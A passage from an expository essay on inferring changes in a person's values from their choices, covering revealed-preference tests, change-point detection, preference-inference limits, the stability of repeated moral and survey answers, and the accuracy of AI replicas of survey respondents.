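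In a longer record, a contradiction may involve several purchases, as when the donor reveals a preference for A over B, for B over C, and for C over A. A person reveals a preference for A over B by buying A when B cost no more, and the preference is strict if B cost less. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out any cycle of revealed preferences in which at least one is strict. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, explain why the test needs the assumption that more is better. Without it, any set of purchases would be consistent with indifference between all bundles.

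In 1967, the economist Afriat proved that GARP captures everything a stable ranking implies. If a record satisfies GARP, there is a utility function, which gives each bundle a number, that explains every purchase in the record. Finding one means finding a utility u for each bundle and a positive number λ for each purchase, the value of an extra pound at the time, such that

u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × (cost of bundle s − cost of bundle t, at the prices of purchase t)

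for every pair of purchases s and t. In the donor's case, the other bundle cost £2 less each time, so u(2) ≤ u(1) − 2λ(1) and u(1) ≤ u(2) − 2λ(2). Each bundle would need a lower utility than the other, which is impossible. For long records, a computer can check the inequalities with linear programming, a standard method for solving many linear constraints at once.

A violation can come from careless choices as well as from a change in preferences. In 1973, Afriat proposed a way to allow for carelessness, which Dziewulski and colleagues call the cost-efficiency approach. Suppose the donor may waste up to 20% of the budget. A £10 purchase then reveals a strict preference only over bundles that cost less than £8. The bundle the donor turned down cost exactly £8 both times, so the contradiction disappears, and the donor may have been indifferent between the two all along. With a 19% limit, the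 contradiction would remain. The two purchases therefore show that either the donor's preferences changed or the donor wasted at least a fifth of the budget in one of the years, but they can't show which.

Passing the test is weak evidence that values are stable, because a growing budget can keep the test from detecting a large change. Suppose the donor had £20 to give in the second year and bought 8 meals and 4 nets. The share of the money going to meals would have risen from 20% to 80%, as before. But those items would have cost £16 in the first year, which was more than the donor had. The first purchase therefore doesn't show that the donor preferred what they bought to that bundle, so the two choices can't contradict each other.

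GARP also doesn't depend on the order of the purchases, but a monitor can use the order to look for a lasting change. The purchases before the change should be consistent with one another, as should those after it, and the contradictions should involve purchases from both periods. If the donor were merely careless, contradictions would also appear within each period.

### Finding the date of a change

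Aprem and Krishnamurthy (2016), in *Utility Change Point Detection in Online Social Media*, turned this pattern into a test for a change at an unknown time. In their model, a person maximises

- v(x) before the change point, and
- v(x) + α·x from the change point on.

The base utility v can be any function, as long as more is better and v is concave, which roughly means that returns diminish. The list α gives each good a constant bonus per extra unit. The donor's two purchases fit this model if the bonus per meal is large enough from the second year on.

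Aprem and Krishnamurthy extended Afriat's inequalities to include the bonus. Without errors in the data, a date is a possible change point if the extended inequalities have a solution for it. Real data contain errors, so there may be no such date. Aprem and Krishnamurthy therefore calculate the smallest adjustment that would make the inequalities hold for each candidate date, and choose the date that needs the least. At the true change point, the adjustment only has to make up for the errors, whereas at a wrong date it also has to cover purchases on the wrong side of the change. This search will produce a best date even for a person who never changed, so a monitor should also check how much adjustment a constant utility would need, and flag a change only if allowing for one reduces the adjustment by more than chance would.

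The researchers tested the revealed-preference method on simulated choices between two goods, with a change in preferences at step 26, and compared it with CUSUM. They gave CUSUM a large advantage by supplying the exact utility functions from before and after the change. Across 1,000 simulations, they judged the two methods comparable, given how much less the revealed-preference method assumed. However, the simulated change had exactly the form that the revealed-preference method looks for, so the test did not show how well the method would handle gradual or temporary changes.

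Aprem and Krishnamurthy applied the method to real data from the Yahoo Buzz Game, a 2005 fantasy market in which players traded shares in competing technologies. Each technology had a "buzz" score based on how many people searched for it on Yahoo. They looked at the market for two wireless technologies, WiFi and WiMAX, from 1 to 29 April, treating the buzz scores as prices and the average daily share prices as quantities bought. The data for the whole period violated Afriat's conditions, but the data up to 17 April satisfied them, and the method put the change point at 18 April. The smallest bonus that explained the change was 5.9 for WiMAX and zero for WiFi.

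This result is little evidence that the method can detect a change in one person's values. The share prices came from many traders, and a market's behaviour can change because different people are trading, even if nobody's preferences have changed. Aprem and Krishnamurthy attribute the change to Intel's announcement of a WiMAX chip, although in a chart caption they attribute it to a new WiFi product. An explanation found after the fact is weak confirmation, especially in an industry where companies make announcements all the time. And if the chip announcement was the cause, the traders had learned something about WiMAX's prospects, which need not have changed what they valued.

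### How much tastes must have changed

If the bonus can change in every period, the model is much too flexible. Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015) proved in *Prices versus preferences* that even if the bonus can change freely for only one good, the model can explain any record of purchases in which the quantity of that good is never the same twice.

The proof uses "virtual prices". A person who likes a good less than before behaves as if its price had risen, and a person who likes it more behaves as if its price had fallen. A meal cost £2 in the donor's second year, but if meals had become worth just over £1 more to the donor than before, the donor would act as if a meal cost slightly less than £1. At that price, 4 meals and 2 nets are cheaper than 2 meals and 4 nets, so buying the first bundle no longer reveals a preference for it over the second, which removes the contradiction.

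The same method works on any record in which the quantity of some good is different in every period. If the taste for that good falls far enough in every period, its virtual price becomes so high that the rest of the bundle hardly affects the cost. Bundles with more of the good then cost more, and ranking bundles by that one quantity cannot produce a cycle.

The fact that a change in taste can explain some purchases is no evidence that one occurred. It is more useful to ask how small a change would be enough to explain them. For the donor, a rise of just over £1 in the value of a meal would be enough. But so would a fall of just over £1 in the value of a net, because the donor would then treat a £1 net as if it cost more than £2. We therefore can't tell from the purchases whether the donor came to care more about neighbours or less about strangers.

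Adams and colleagues looked for the smallest changes in taste that could explain the decline of smoking in Britain. Tobacco became more expensive relative to other goods between 1980 and 2000, so people might have smoked less without any change in taste. The researchers used data from the Family Expenditure Survey, which records the spending of 7,000 randomly selected households a year. They used every second year, partly to reduce the influence of habit. They followed people who were 25 to 35 in 1980, divided them by whether they had stayed at school beyond the minimum leaving age, and examined light, moderate and heavy smokers in each group. To reduce the problem of growing budgets, they compared the years at spending levels chosen to make contradictions as easy as possible to detect.

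Price alone could not explain the behaviour of any of the six groups. Among light and moderate smokers, the taste for tobacco fell significantly further for the more educated. Among heavy smokers, the difference by education was not significant, and the taste of the less educated did not change significantly in several periods. Adams and colleagues also took drinking into account for moderate and heavy smokers, and the difference by education then remained significant only for moderate smokers who drank little.

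The survey questioned different households each time, so these are changes in groups, not in identified people. To connect the years, the researchers had to assume that changing tastes never altered the ranking of smokers from lightest to heaviest within an education group. They call this assumption "strong but not incredible". A monitor with a continuous record of one person would not need this assumption.

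The findings for heavy smokers are also hard to interpret. Adams and colleagues think heavy smokers' tastes may be more stable because nicotine addiction has a partly genetic basis. But a heavy smoker could come to value health much more and still fail to quit. In the spending data, that person would look the same as one whose values had not changed.

### Changes in which considerations count

Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze (2020), in *Revealed Deliberate Preference Changes*, deal with the excess flexibility by limiting the kinds of change a person can make. They call a change deliberate if the person knows what triggered it and regards the new behaviour as better than the old.

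In their model, each option is described by the attributes it has. A job candidate, for example, may or may not be college educated, experienced, or Black. At any time, only some attributes are relevant to the person's choices. The person has a fixed ranking of combinations of attributes and chooses the option whose relevant attributes rank highest. Between periods, the person becomes aware of certain attributes and can start or stop using only those. The person chooses among the available sets of relevant attributes according to a second fixed ranking, the "meta-preference". An employer who notices that race has been influencing their hiring may decide to ignore it from then on.

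Because the rankings never change, choices can contradict the model. If the same attributes are relevant in two periods, the choices must be the same. An employer who favours white candidates over otherwise identical Black ones can become indifferent between them by no longer considering race. But to start favouring Black candidates, the employer must also have become aware of something new, such as an affirmative action policy. If no new attribute could account for such a reversal, the model would be wrong. In the model of Adams and colleagues, a change in tastes could explain the reversal.

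Even under these restrictions, choices from a single period may not show why a person made them. Boissonnet and colleagues imagine two employers who are both indifferent between Black and non-Black candidates. One takes race into account but thinks it makes no difference to productivity, while the other refuses on principle to consider it. When both learn of an affirmative action policy, the first may begin to favour Black candidates while the second remains indifferent. Their different reactions would show that they had different reasons for their earlier indifference.

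The model assumes that an observer sees the person's choices from every possible menu in every period, including all the options that tie for best. With three attributes, there are seven possible options and 127 menus. No donor will answer 127 questions a month, so in practice a monitor could check only part of what the model implies.

If we think of values as weights, dropping an attribute means setting its weight to zero. The model cannot represent smaller changes, such as a donor coming to care somewhat more about closeness. It also leaves out changes of belief. Boissonnet and colleagues explain that becoming aware of something is different from learning a fact about it, since even a remark that an event might or might not happen can change a decision. For example, a friend might ask the donor whether they had ever thought about the shelter down the road. The donor's next gift might then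 go there, although the donor had learned nothing new about either cause.

### Many goals for the same behaviour

All these tests treat a choice as evidence of what a person wants, and at most allow for some error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what follows if the observer doesn't know how rational the person is. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents the person's goals, and a "planner", which turns those goals into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer has to infer both the reward function and the planner from behaviour alone.

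Any reward function is provably compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner, meaning a rule that turns goals into actions. This is because there is always a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is. A donor's record of giving is therefore compatible with any reward function when paired with such a planner.

| The donor's goal | How the donor pursues it |
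|---|---|
| To do good and to stand by neighbours | Fairly well |
| To do as little good as possible and to neglect neighbours | So badly that the gifts usually achieve the opposite |
| Nothing | By giving out of habit, with no goal in mind |
| To make exactly the gifts that the donor makes | Perfectly |

More observations will not help, because each description predicts the same gifts in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer can predict everything the person will do, and even then the goals remain unknown. In the more familiar problem, many reward functions explain the actions of a perfectly rational person, but watching the person in enough different environments narrows the possibilities down.

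Choosing the simplest explanation of the donor's behaviour does not reliably identify the donor's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any complete description of the donor's goals and planner must contain enough information to generate the donor's behaviour. Descriptions in which the donor has no goal, or aims at exactly the gifts they make, need hardly anything more, so they are among the simplest. The description of the perverse donor is about as simple as that of the sensible one, because reversing both the goals and the planner takes only a few extra instructions.

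Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the description most people would accept is more complicated than these. It would have to specify, for example, how strongly irrelevant numbers influence what someone will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They present this as a conjecture, not a proof. The results on simplicity also depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible description is the shortest.

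All the descriptions make the same predictions about the next gift, so a monitor can still detect that behaviour has changed. But it needs further assumptions to attribute the change to the person's goals. If any goals fit any behaviour, then the donor's old goals also fit the new gifts, combined with a different planner. The donor may have kept the same values and become worse, or better, at acting on them. An assistant that chose the wrong explanation could harm the donor, and one that believed the donor was perverse would try to direct the money to where it did least good.

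Armstrong and Mindermann note that people judge one another's preferences and mistakes all the time and often agree, so people must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour alone. They hope that a few modest assumptions about goals and planners will be enough to infer the rest from data. The standard choice model already includes one such assumption, that b is positive. If b could be negative, a perverse donor with b = −2.2 and weights of −0.8 and −0.6 would give exactly as the sensible one does. Requiring b to be positive means assuming that people choose what they value more often than not, which few observers would dispute.

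It is less safe to assume that people choose correctly apart from random noise, because they also make systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work that estimates preferences together with particular biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards. They also say that a promising method is to start with a noisily rational planner and adapt it to fit someone who errs systematically.

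Detecting a change in values requires assuming that the planner, the process that turns a person's goals into choices, stayed the same. If the same planner produces new behaviour in the same situations, the goals must have changed, because one planner with one set of goals can produce only one pattern of behaviour. The observer needn't know what the planner is. But people get tired, learn things and notice things they had overlooked, and each of these changes the planner.

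### Carelessness or a change in weights

A fall in b, the donor's consistency, can look like a change in values. If the weights stay the same, halving b from 2.2 to 1.1 lowers the probability of a distant gift from 90% to 75%. Moving the weights from 0.8 on good done and 0.6 on closeness to about 0.64 and 0.77 would have the same effect. An observer who saw only choices between this one pair of causes couldn't tell which change had occurred, no matter how many choices they saw.

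Choices involving other trade-offs can help distinguish these explanations. Carelessness moves every probability closer to 50%, whereas a change in weights affects different choices differently. The table shows the probability, calculated from the model, that the donor picks each option described. The last column is for a donor who now thinks less of the usual distant programme in particular.

| Option and its alternative | Before | b halved | Weights changed | Belief changed |
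|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual distant cause, over the usual local one | 90% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| A new distant cause, over a local one that does 1 unit less good per pound | 61% | 55% | 43% | 61% |
| The more effective of two local causes, by 1 unit | 85% | 71% | 80% | 85% |
| The local one of two equally effective causes | 79% | 66% | 85% | 79% |
| A local cause, over a distant one that does 1 unit less good | 96% | 82% | 96% | 96% |

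A choice between two equally effective causes is especially useful for distinguishing carelessness from a greater concern for closeness. A careless donor picks the local cause less often than before, while a donor who has come to care more about closeness picks it more often. Choices in which one option is better in every respect serve as a control. If the donor starts picking the worse option, the likely reason is carelessness, since neither a greater concern for closeness nor a greater concern for doing good would favour it.

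Carelessness and changed weights also have different effects on the point at which the donor is equally likely to choose either cause. At first, the distant cause has to do 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 units more good per pound to make up for being far away. This exchange rate doesn't depend on b, so a careless donor keeps the same rate and only makes more errors on either side of it. The new weights raise the rate to about 1.2 units. In the table, the new distant cause has an advantage of 1 unit, which is between the two rates. Carelessness can therefore lower the probability of choosing it as far as 50%, but only the change in weights lowers it further.

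If the weights have changed, the donor would have to make about 34 choices between equally effective causes, on average, before the evidence favoured changed weights over a halved b by 20 to 1. The calculation also assumes that a careless donor is equally careless about every choice. Someone who rushes the difficult comparisons but takes care over the obvious ones could pass the control and still give unreliable answers on the trade-offs that matter. Repeated-choice experiments could measure how much b varies for real people.

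As with the thirsty mice, choices between causes can't show whether a donor has become careless or has come to care equally less about doing good and about neighbours. To tell these apart, the monitor needs to see the donor trade those concerns against something else, such as their own money. Suppose the donor used to pay up to £10 extra to do one more unit of good. If they now cared half as much, and money mattered to them as much as before, they would pay only up to £5. If they had just become careless, their limit would still be about £10, but they would follow it less reliably.

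### Beliefs that look like values

The donor with a changed belief now thinks the usual distant programme does just under 2.4 units of good per pound instead of 3, which lowers its weighted advantage from 1.0 to 0.5. This donor is easy to recognise in the table because every choice that doesn't involve the programme stays the same.

A new belief is much harder to recognise if it is general. Suppose the donor reads about exaggerated claims in foreign aid and now subtracts 0.625 units from the advertised figure for every distant cause. With a weight of 0.8 on good done, each distant cause loses 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5 points compared with every local one, exactly as if the weight on closeness had risen from 0.6 to 1.1. When two causes have equal advertised figures, the donor now chooses the local one more often, but no choice between causes with advertised figures can show whether the reason is doubt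 about distant charities or attachment to local ones.

The decline of smoking may be an example of this confusion. Adams and colleagues cite surveys in which the share of people who believed that smoking caused heart disease rose from 26% in 1984 to 81% in 1996. Someone who had always cared about their heart would have had a new reason to stop, without any change in how much they valued health or pleasure. In the model, this would appear as a weaker taste for tobacco. The belief also spread more among the more educated, from 45% to 83%, than among the less educated, from 40% to 72%, which matches the pattern in tastes. (Both 1984 figures by education are higher than the overall figure, so they can't describe the same sample, and the trend is more trustworthy than the levels.) Adams and colleagues suggest a link between information and taste but leave a formal test for later. Such a test would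 need data on the beliefs and spending of the same people, and the belief and spending figures here came from separate surveys.

A monitor can get some of the missing information by asking the donor how much good each programme does. If the answer is still 3 units, a changed belief about effectiveness can't explain the fall to 75%. If the answer is 2.7, the changed belief explains a fall from 90% to 84%, and something else must explain the rest. The monitor needs an earlier answer for comparison, so it has to record beliefs as well as choices before any change occurs.

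Asking the donor for their reasons can reveal explanations that nobody had thought to include, such as a friend's remark about the shelter. But people's accounts of their own reasoning are too unstable to settle the matter. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Slovic and Tversky in which people judged which choice was rational in a puzzle about gambles. Some of them reversed their judgment after hearing an argument for one of the answers.

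The most direct test is to hold the information fixed. The monitor could offer the donor a distant programme and a local one, both with results verified by an independent auditor and a refund if either falls short. If the donor's doubts were about exaggerated claims, the donor should return to the old exchange rate of 0.75 units. If the donor still demands much more than that from the distant programme, a change in the weight the donor gives to closeness becomes more likely. But the donor may not trust the auditor, or may hold some other new belief that the guarantee doesn't cover, such as that local charities will close without their help.

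## How often people contradict themselves when nothing has changed

The calculations so far have assumed a consistency for the donor, usually 90%. One can measure consistency by asking the same question several times within a period too short for values to shift. Researchers who did this with moral choices, risky choices and survey questions found that most people contradict themselves on some of them.

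### The same kidney patients, up to twenty times

Boerstler and colleagues ran two studies in which people chose between pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers swapped the patients' positions on the screen and reordered their features to make participants less likely to recognise a pair and repeat their earlier answer.

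Three of the six pairs were designed to be easy and three to be hard. In one easy pair from the second study, patient A would gain 20 years of life and had two elderly dependents, while patient B would gain five years and had none. Participants chose A 99% of the time. In one hard pair, A had a dependent and had waited longer, but B would gain twice as many years and could work twice as many hours. Participants' answers to this pair split 53% to 47%.

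The stability of a person's answers is the percentage of the time they gave their more frequent answer. In the second study, average stability was at least 99% on each easy pair and 86% to 88% on each hard one. In the first study, the pairs intended to be hard turned out to be easier, and stability on them ranged from 90% to 95%.

Individuals varied widely around these averages. Stability on the hard pairs in the second study ranged from 50%, the lowest possible score, to 100%, and only five of the 52 participants never contradicted themselves on any of the six pairs. The least stable participants were about as consistent as someone tossing a coin, who would average about 59% over 20 tosses because one side usually comes up more often by chance.

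The samples were small. The researchers left out anyone who had answered fewer than half of the questions, which left 19 of 30 people in the first study and 52 of 82 in the second. They also dropped every session in which a participant failed an attention check. The remaining participants were probably more careful than average, but they had nothing at stake, and doctors or patients might answer differently.

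### How often one answer contradicts the last

A stability of 86% sounds high, but it produces many contradictions. Suppose a person gives their usual answer with probability s, independently each time. Two successive answers differ when exactly one of them is the unusual one, which has a probability of

2s(1 − s)

At 86%, the chance that the two answers differ is 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or about 24%. A monitor that flagged every contradiction of a previous answer would flag such a pair almost one time in four, even if the person's values hadn't changed. At 99%, the chance is about 2%.

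If a group's stability averages 86% but varies from person to person as much as it did in the second study, its members contradict themselves closer to 20% of the time on average. Some of them never do, and even those who choose at random contradict themselves only half the time.

### Carelessness or difficulty

On the hard pairs, the unusual answers took longer than the usual ones, with a median of eight seconds against six, whereas careless answers would be expected to be quick. Leaving out answers given in under three seconds made almost no difference to stability. In the second study, participants also had to confirm each choice, and they changed it less than 2% of the time, so accidental selections were probably rare. These results do not rule out fatigue, because a tired person can be both slow and careless.

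The number of features to compare does not explain much either. The easy pair described above differed on all five features, just as the three hard pairs did, yet people gave the same answer to the easy pair 99% of the time.

Stability depended more on how close the two patients' scores were under the weights fitted to each participant. On the hard pairs, Boerstler and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.54 between the gap in scores and stability, where 1 would mean that a larger gap always went with greater stability. This figure may be somewhat too high, because the repeated pairs supplied about a fifth of the answers used to fit the weights, and inconsistent answers to a pair would have pulled its two patients' fitted scores closer together.

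### Models of the same person from different sessions

Six pairs cover only a small part of a person's values, so the researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models. They used random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Each model predicted the participant's choice for every possible pair of patients (5.76 million pairs in the second study), and the researchers counted how often two models made the same prediction.

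| Models compared | Agreement, first study | Agreement, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| One person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| One perfectly consistent rule, different sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |

The last row is a check on the method. The researchers answered the participants' questions with a fixed rule, such as giving the kidney to whoever had waited longer and settling ties by the number of dependents, then by years gained, and so on. The rule is applied the same way every time, so models fitted to its answers disagree only because 60 answers are too few to determine a model exactly. In the second study, these models disagreed on 11% of pairs. The participants' models disagreed on 20%, so roughly nine percentage points came from the participants.

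Boerstler and colleagues take those nine points as evidence that participants changed how they made decisions between sessions. But response noise could produce the same gap. If a person's weights stay constant but 14% of their answers to hard pairs are unusual, each session's model is fitted to a different set of unusual answers, and the models' predictions will differ. A better benchmark would be a simulated person with constant weights and a realistic amount of noise. If that person's models also agreed about 80% of the time, noise alone could explain the real participants' results.

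Surprisingly, models of one person agreed only about six points more often than models of different people. The gap was small partly because the models of different people were built from more data. They used all of each person's sessions, up to 600 answers, while the models of one person used a single session each. Models built from more data contain fewer chance errors, so they agree with each other more often. With equal amounts of data, the gap would probably have been wider.

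### Noise, indifference or short-term change

Some of the wavering may come from indifference. A participant who has no preference between two patients can pick one today and the other tomorrow without any change in values. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients are not indifferent to the outcome, so a system that helps allocate kidneys would still have to recognise these cases.

Researchers can test whether indifference explains contradictions by offering people a neutral answer. In an earlier experiment, 288 people rated six moral dilemmas about whether someone should cause one person's death to save five others. They used a seven-point scale with "neither" in the middle, and rated the same dilemmas again about a week later. On average, 14% of ratings switched sides of the scale, ranging from 8% to 20% across dilemmas. The typical reversal covered more than three points. The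 people who reversed could have answered "neither" but took opposite sides a week apart, so indifference cannot explain every contradiction.

When 241 of these people rated the dilemmas a third time, the changes had generally not lasted, and people who had changed a rating once were more likely to change it again. Some had thought about or discussed the dilemmas between rounds, and 16% said this had changed their mind, but they accounted for only about a fifth of the reversals. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) also found that reasons could not easily explain most changes. Judgments about dilemmas were about as stable as answers to two general questionnaires on morality, which suggests that the instability is not limited to artificial dilemmas.

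How much a third answer helps a monitor depends on the earlier record. Suppose a person has answered A and then B, with no earlier record. If their answers vary only by chance, the third is equally likely to be A or B, however consistent the person usually is, because either of the first two could have been the unusual one. If a long record shows that they usually answer A 86% of the time, chance alone would produce a second B only 14% of the time. If they now favoured B as firmly as they once favoured A, they would give a second B 86% of the time. A second B therefore multiplies the odds of a shift, relative to chance variation, by about six.

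Contradictions may also come from preference noise, such as a mood that lasts a day or two. If so, two answers from the same session should agree more often than two answers from different days. With independent response noise, the two rates of agreement would be equal. The second kidney study allows this comparison because each pair appeared twice per session. Moods would also make unusual answers cluster, which raises the rate of false alarms, as clustered appeals do.

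### Risky choices and games for money

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, repeated 17 tasks with 2,058 American adults after roughly two to four weeks. Several tasks involved risk, such as deciding whether to take a vaccine with a 5% chance of killing them to avoid a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it. Average agreement between first and second answers was 81.7%, compared with 59.2% for random answers. For yes-or-no questions, agreement is the share of identical answers, but ratings and numerical answers earned partial credit for being close, so people gave identical answers less often than the 81.7% suggests.

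As a group, the participants barely changed. About 45.1% refused the vaccine the first time and 44.8% the second, and their average willingness to buy 40 products at various prices was practically the same both times. Individuals may have changed more, because people who switch in opposite directions cancel out in these figures. Toubia and colleagues estimated each person's general aversion to risk only once, so their data do not show how stable it is.

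People also change their choices when real money is at stake. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had 1,052 American adults play five economic games for money and play them again two weeks later. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's second choices differed from their first by 0.21 on average. Predicting the group's average choice for everyone would have been off by 0.28, so a person's own earlier choice was only a moderately better guide. But choices in these games also depend on what players expect of one another, and those expectations can change without any change in values. In the trust game, for example, a player can send money to another person, who may return some of it or keep it all.

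### AI replicas scored against people's own consistency

Both projects used the second round of answers to evaluate AI replicas of the participants. A replica is a language model that receives a person's answers to other questions, or an interview with them, and answers new questions as that person would. Park and colleagues tested their replicas on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The current version of their study uses the model Claude Opus 5.5.

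| | General Social Survey (Park and colleagues) | 17 repeated tasks (Toubia and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Without knowing the person | 59.3% (most common answer) | 59.2% (random answers) |
| AI replica | 72.8% | 71.7% |
| The person's own second answers | 79.5% | 81.7% |

Toubia and colleagues report that their replicas are 88% as accurate as the participants' own second answers, but random answers would be 72% as accurate. Their replicas close 56% of the gap between random answers and the participants' own consistency, and those of Park and colleagues close 67%.

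A model can sometimes predict a person's next answer better than their previous answer does, because the previous answer may have been unusual, whereas a good model predicts the usual one. If someone gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 86% of the time, their previous answer matches the next one only 76% of the time, but a model that always predicted the usual answer would be right 86% of the time. For yes-or-no questions with 79.5% agreement, the best possible model would score about 88% if the person were equally stable on every question. If the person were certain about some questions and tossed a coin on the rest, no model could beat 79.5%. In the first case, better modelling could remove many of the mismatches that now look like noise to a monitor.

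Replicas also make errors unrelated to response noise. Only 4% of the replicas that Toubia and colleagues built refused the risky vaccine, compared with about 45% of the people they were supposed to represent. A monitor that compared people with these replicas would falsely report a change in at least four people in ten because of the model's bias.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tried six other models on the same 17 tasks and got accuracies between 67.8% and 72.0%. Across people, the correlations between their answers to a question and their replicas' answers were mostly below 0.3, and for about half the tasks they were no better than chance. The replicas captured how people tend to answer much better than how one person differs from another. Their answers were also too close to the middle for people who answered high or low. A monitor using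 them would therefore raise most of its false alarms about people with unusual views.

In a separate test with survey data from the COVID-19 pandemic, Zhang and Ma gave the replicas the date and a description of what was happening at the time. The models usually recognised this information, but it made almost no difference to most models' accuracy. A person who adjusts to events will appear to have diverged from a replica that does not.

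### Preferences that move within one survey

People's answers can also change systematically during a survey. In *Modeling Dynamic Effects in Repeated-Measures Experiments Involving Preference/Choice*, DeSarbo, Lehmann and Hollman (2004) asked 162 students to rate 27 imaginary apartments that differed in rent, size, safety and seven other features. They varied the order so that each apartment appeared equally often at every position, so differences between the apartments could not explain a change in answers during the survey.

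The researchers then looked for change points in the weights of the group as a whole. They scored each model on how closely it fit the data, with a penalty for each extra weight. The best model had one change point, after the eighth apartment.

| Feature | Weight in apartments 1–8 | Weight in apartments 9–27 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 4.75 | 6.73 |
| Size | 6.71 | 4.44 |
| Rent | −5.10 | −5.67 |

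The change was large enough to reverse students' preference between a cheap, unsafe apartment and an expensive, safe one that was otherwise the same. They preferred the cheap one according to the early weights and the safe one according to the later weights.

DeSarbo and colleagues cannot say whether learning, fatigue or a shortcut in answering caused the change. The later weights may reflect better-considered preferences, or just a more efficient way of filling in the form. Predictions for three extra apartments were more accurate when students rated them at the end, but that would be expected under either explanation. The change was significant on a standard test, though they concede that the test is questionable because they had used the same data to choose the change point. The weights describe the whole group, so they do not show how many students changed.

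A monitor that estimates the donor's weights from a short sign-up survey could wrongly flag this kind of adjustment as a value shift. Leaving the first few answers out of the fitted model would fix this. The same effect may have contributed to the kidney results, if participants were still working out their approach in the first session.

### Setting a threshold with control questions

Because stability varies so much between people and between questions, a monitor cannot use the same threshold for everyone. Before testing for a shift, it can measure the donor's noise by repeating control questions at intervals. It should change the order and wording of the options between repetitions, because a donor who remembers their last answer may repeat it to be consistent and appear more stable than they are.

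The table shows how often a person whose values have not changed would give several unusual answers out of ten, assuming the answers are independent.

| Unusual answers in ten | 99% stability | 86% stability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 0.4% | 42% |
| 3 or more | 0.01% | 15% |
| 4 or more | Less than 0.001% | 4% |
| 5 or more | Less than 0.001% | 0.7% |

Two unusual answers to an easy question are about as surprising as five to a hard one. A monitor that flagged every question after two unusual answers in ten would rarely raise a false alarm on the easy questions, but would do so on 42% of the hard ones.

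Measuring stability takes many repetitions. With 20 answers to one question and a true stability of 86%, the estimate has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the donor could easily appear to be 78% or 94% stable. The choice model reduces this problem by combining the answers to different control questions. It sets ln(s/(1 − s)), where s is stability, equal to b times the weighted advantage. This product is 1.8 at 86% stability and 4.6 at 99%. The monitor can therefore use all the repeated answers to estimate b, then calculate the expected noise for pairs it has never repeated. This works only if the donor takes about the same care over every comparison.

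The repetitions should also be spread over a realistic period. Control questions repeated within two weeks won't capture the effects of moods and circumstances that vary over months, so a threshold based on them will be too low for a record that covers years.

### Why the hard cases matter most

Hard cases reveal where a person draws the line between two options, as Boerstler and colleagues note, so a monitor can't avoid noise by asking only easy questions. Suppose the donor's weights change enough to reduce b times the weighted advantage by 1 on every pair. The next table applies the earlier formula for detection delay, with a threshold of ln 1000.

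| Usual answer before the shift | Same answer after the shift | Contradicts the previous answer before any shift | Approximate detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27% | 50% of the time | 62 choices |
| 86% | 69% | 24% of the time | 76 choices |
| 99% | 97% | 2% of the time | 713 choices |

The shift can be detected soonest from the questions the donor answers least consistently. This is true of the model in general because, for a small shift, the evidence from each choice is proportional to s(1 − s), and the rate of contradiction is 2s(1 − s). When the donor always gives the same answer to a question, the options are so far apart that a small change in the weights doesn't affect the answer.

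Easy questions are better at detecting a complete reversal. If the donor used to give one answer 99% of the time and now gives the other just as reliably, two answers are enough to reach the threshold. At 86%, it takes at least four answers. If the donor was equally likely to give either answer, a reversal leaves the probabilities at 50%, so the question can't detect it.

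## How values change over months and years

The earlier calculations started with an assumed 1% chance that the donor had changed, which the monitor then updated using the last ten gifts. A realistic starting figure has to come from studies that follow the same people for years, because public opinion can shift without anyone changing their mind. In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question, as Kiley and Vaisey (2020) recount in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*. Such a trend can occur because older people die and younger people with different views take their place.

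A panel study avoids this problem by putting the same questions to the same people at intervals. Each round of questions is a wave.

### What a third wave adds

People in panel studies often give a different answer when asked the same question again. The political scientist Philip Converse offered an influential explanation in 1964. In Kiley and Vaisey's account, he argued that many people have no clear opinion on most public policy issues, so they make up an answer during the interview and may make up another one next time. They are more consistent on issues that get a lot of media attention. If Converse was right, most changed answers are random departures from a baseline. The opposing view is that people revise their opinions as they learn things and meet new people, and keep the revised opinion until something else changes it.

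Two waves of a survey aren't enough to distinguish real change in people's values from noise in their answers. If the correlation between answers in the first wave and the second is 0.6, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else, either noise or real change could have lowered it.

A third wave of answers helps distinguish real change from noise. If people's opinions stay the same and only noise varies, their first and third answers will be as similar as their first and second. If their opinions are changing, the first and third answers will be less similar, because change accumulates over time.

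The sociologist David Heise published a method based on this idea in 1969. It treats each answer as a true position plus noise. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that comes from true positions. Stability is the correlation between people's true positions in two different waves. The correlation between two neighbouring waves is then reliability multiplied by stability, and the correlation between the first and third waves is reliability multiplied by the stability of both intervals. If r12, r23 and r13 are the three correlations, it follows that

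- reliability = r12 × r23 / r13
- stability from the first wave to the third = r13² / (r12 × r23)

If r12 and r23 are both 0.6 and r13 is 0.5, reliability is 0.36/0.5 = 0.72 and stability is 0.25/0.36 = 0.69. The table compares these results with the two extreme cases.

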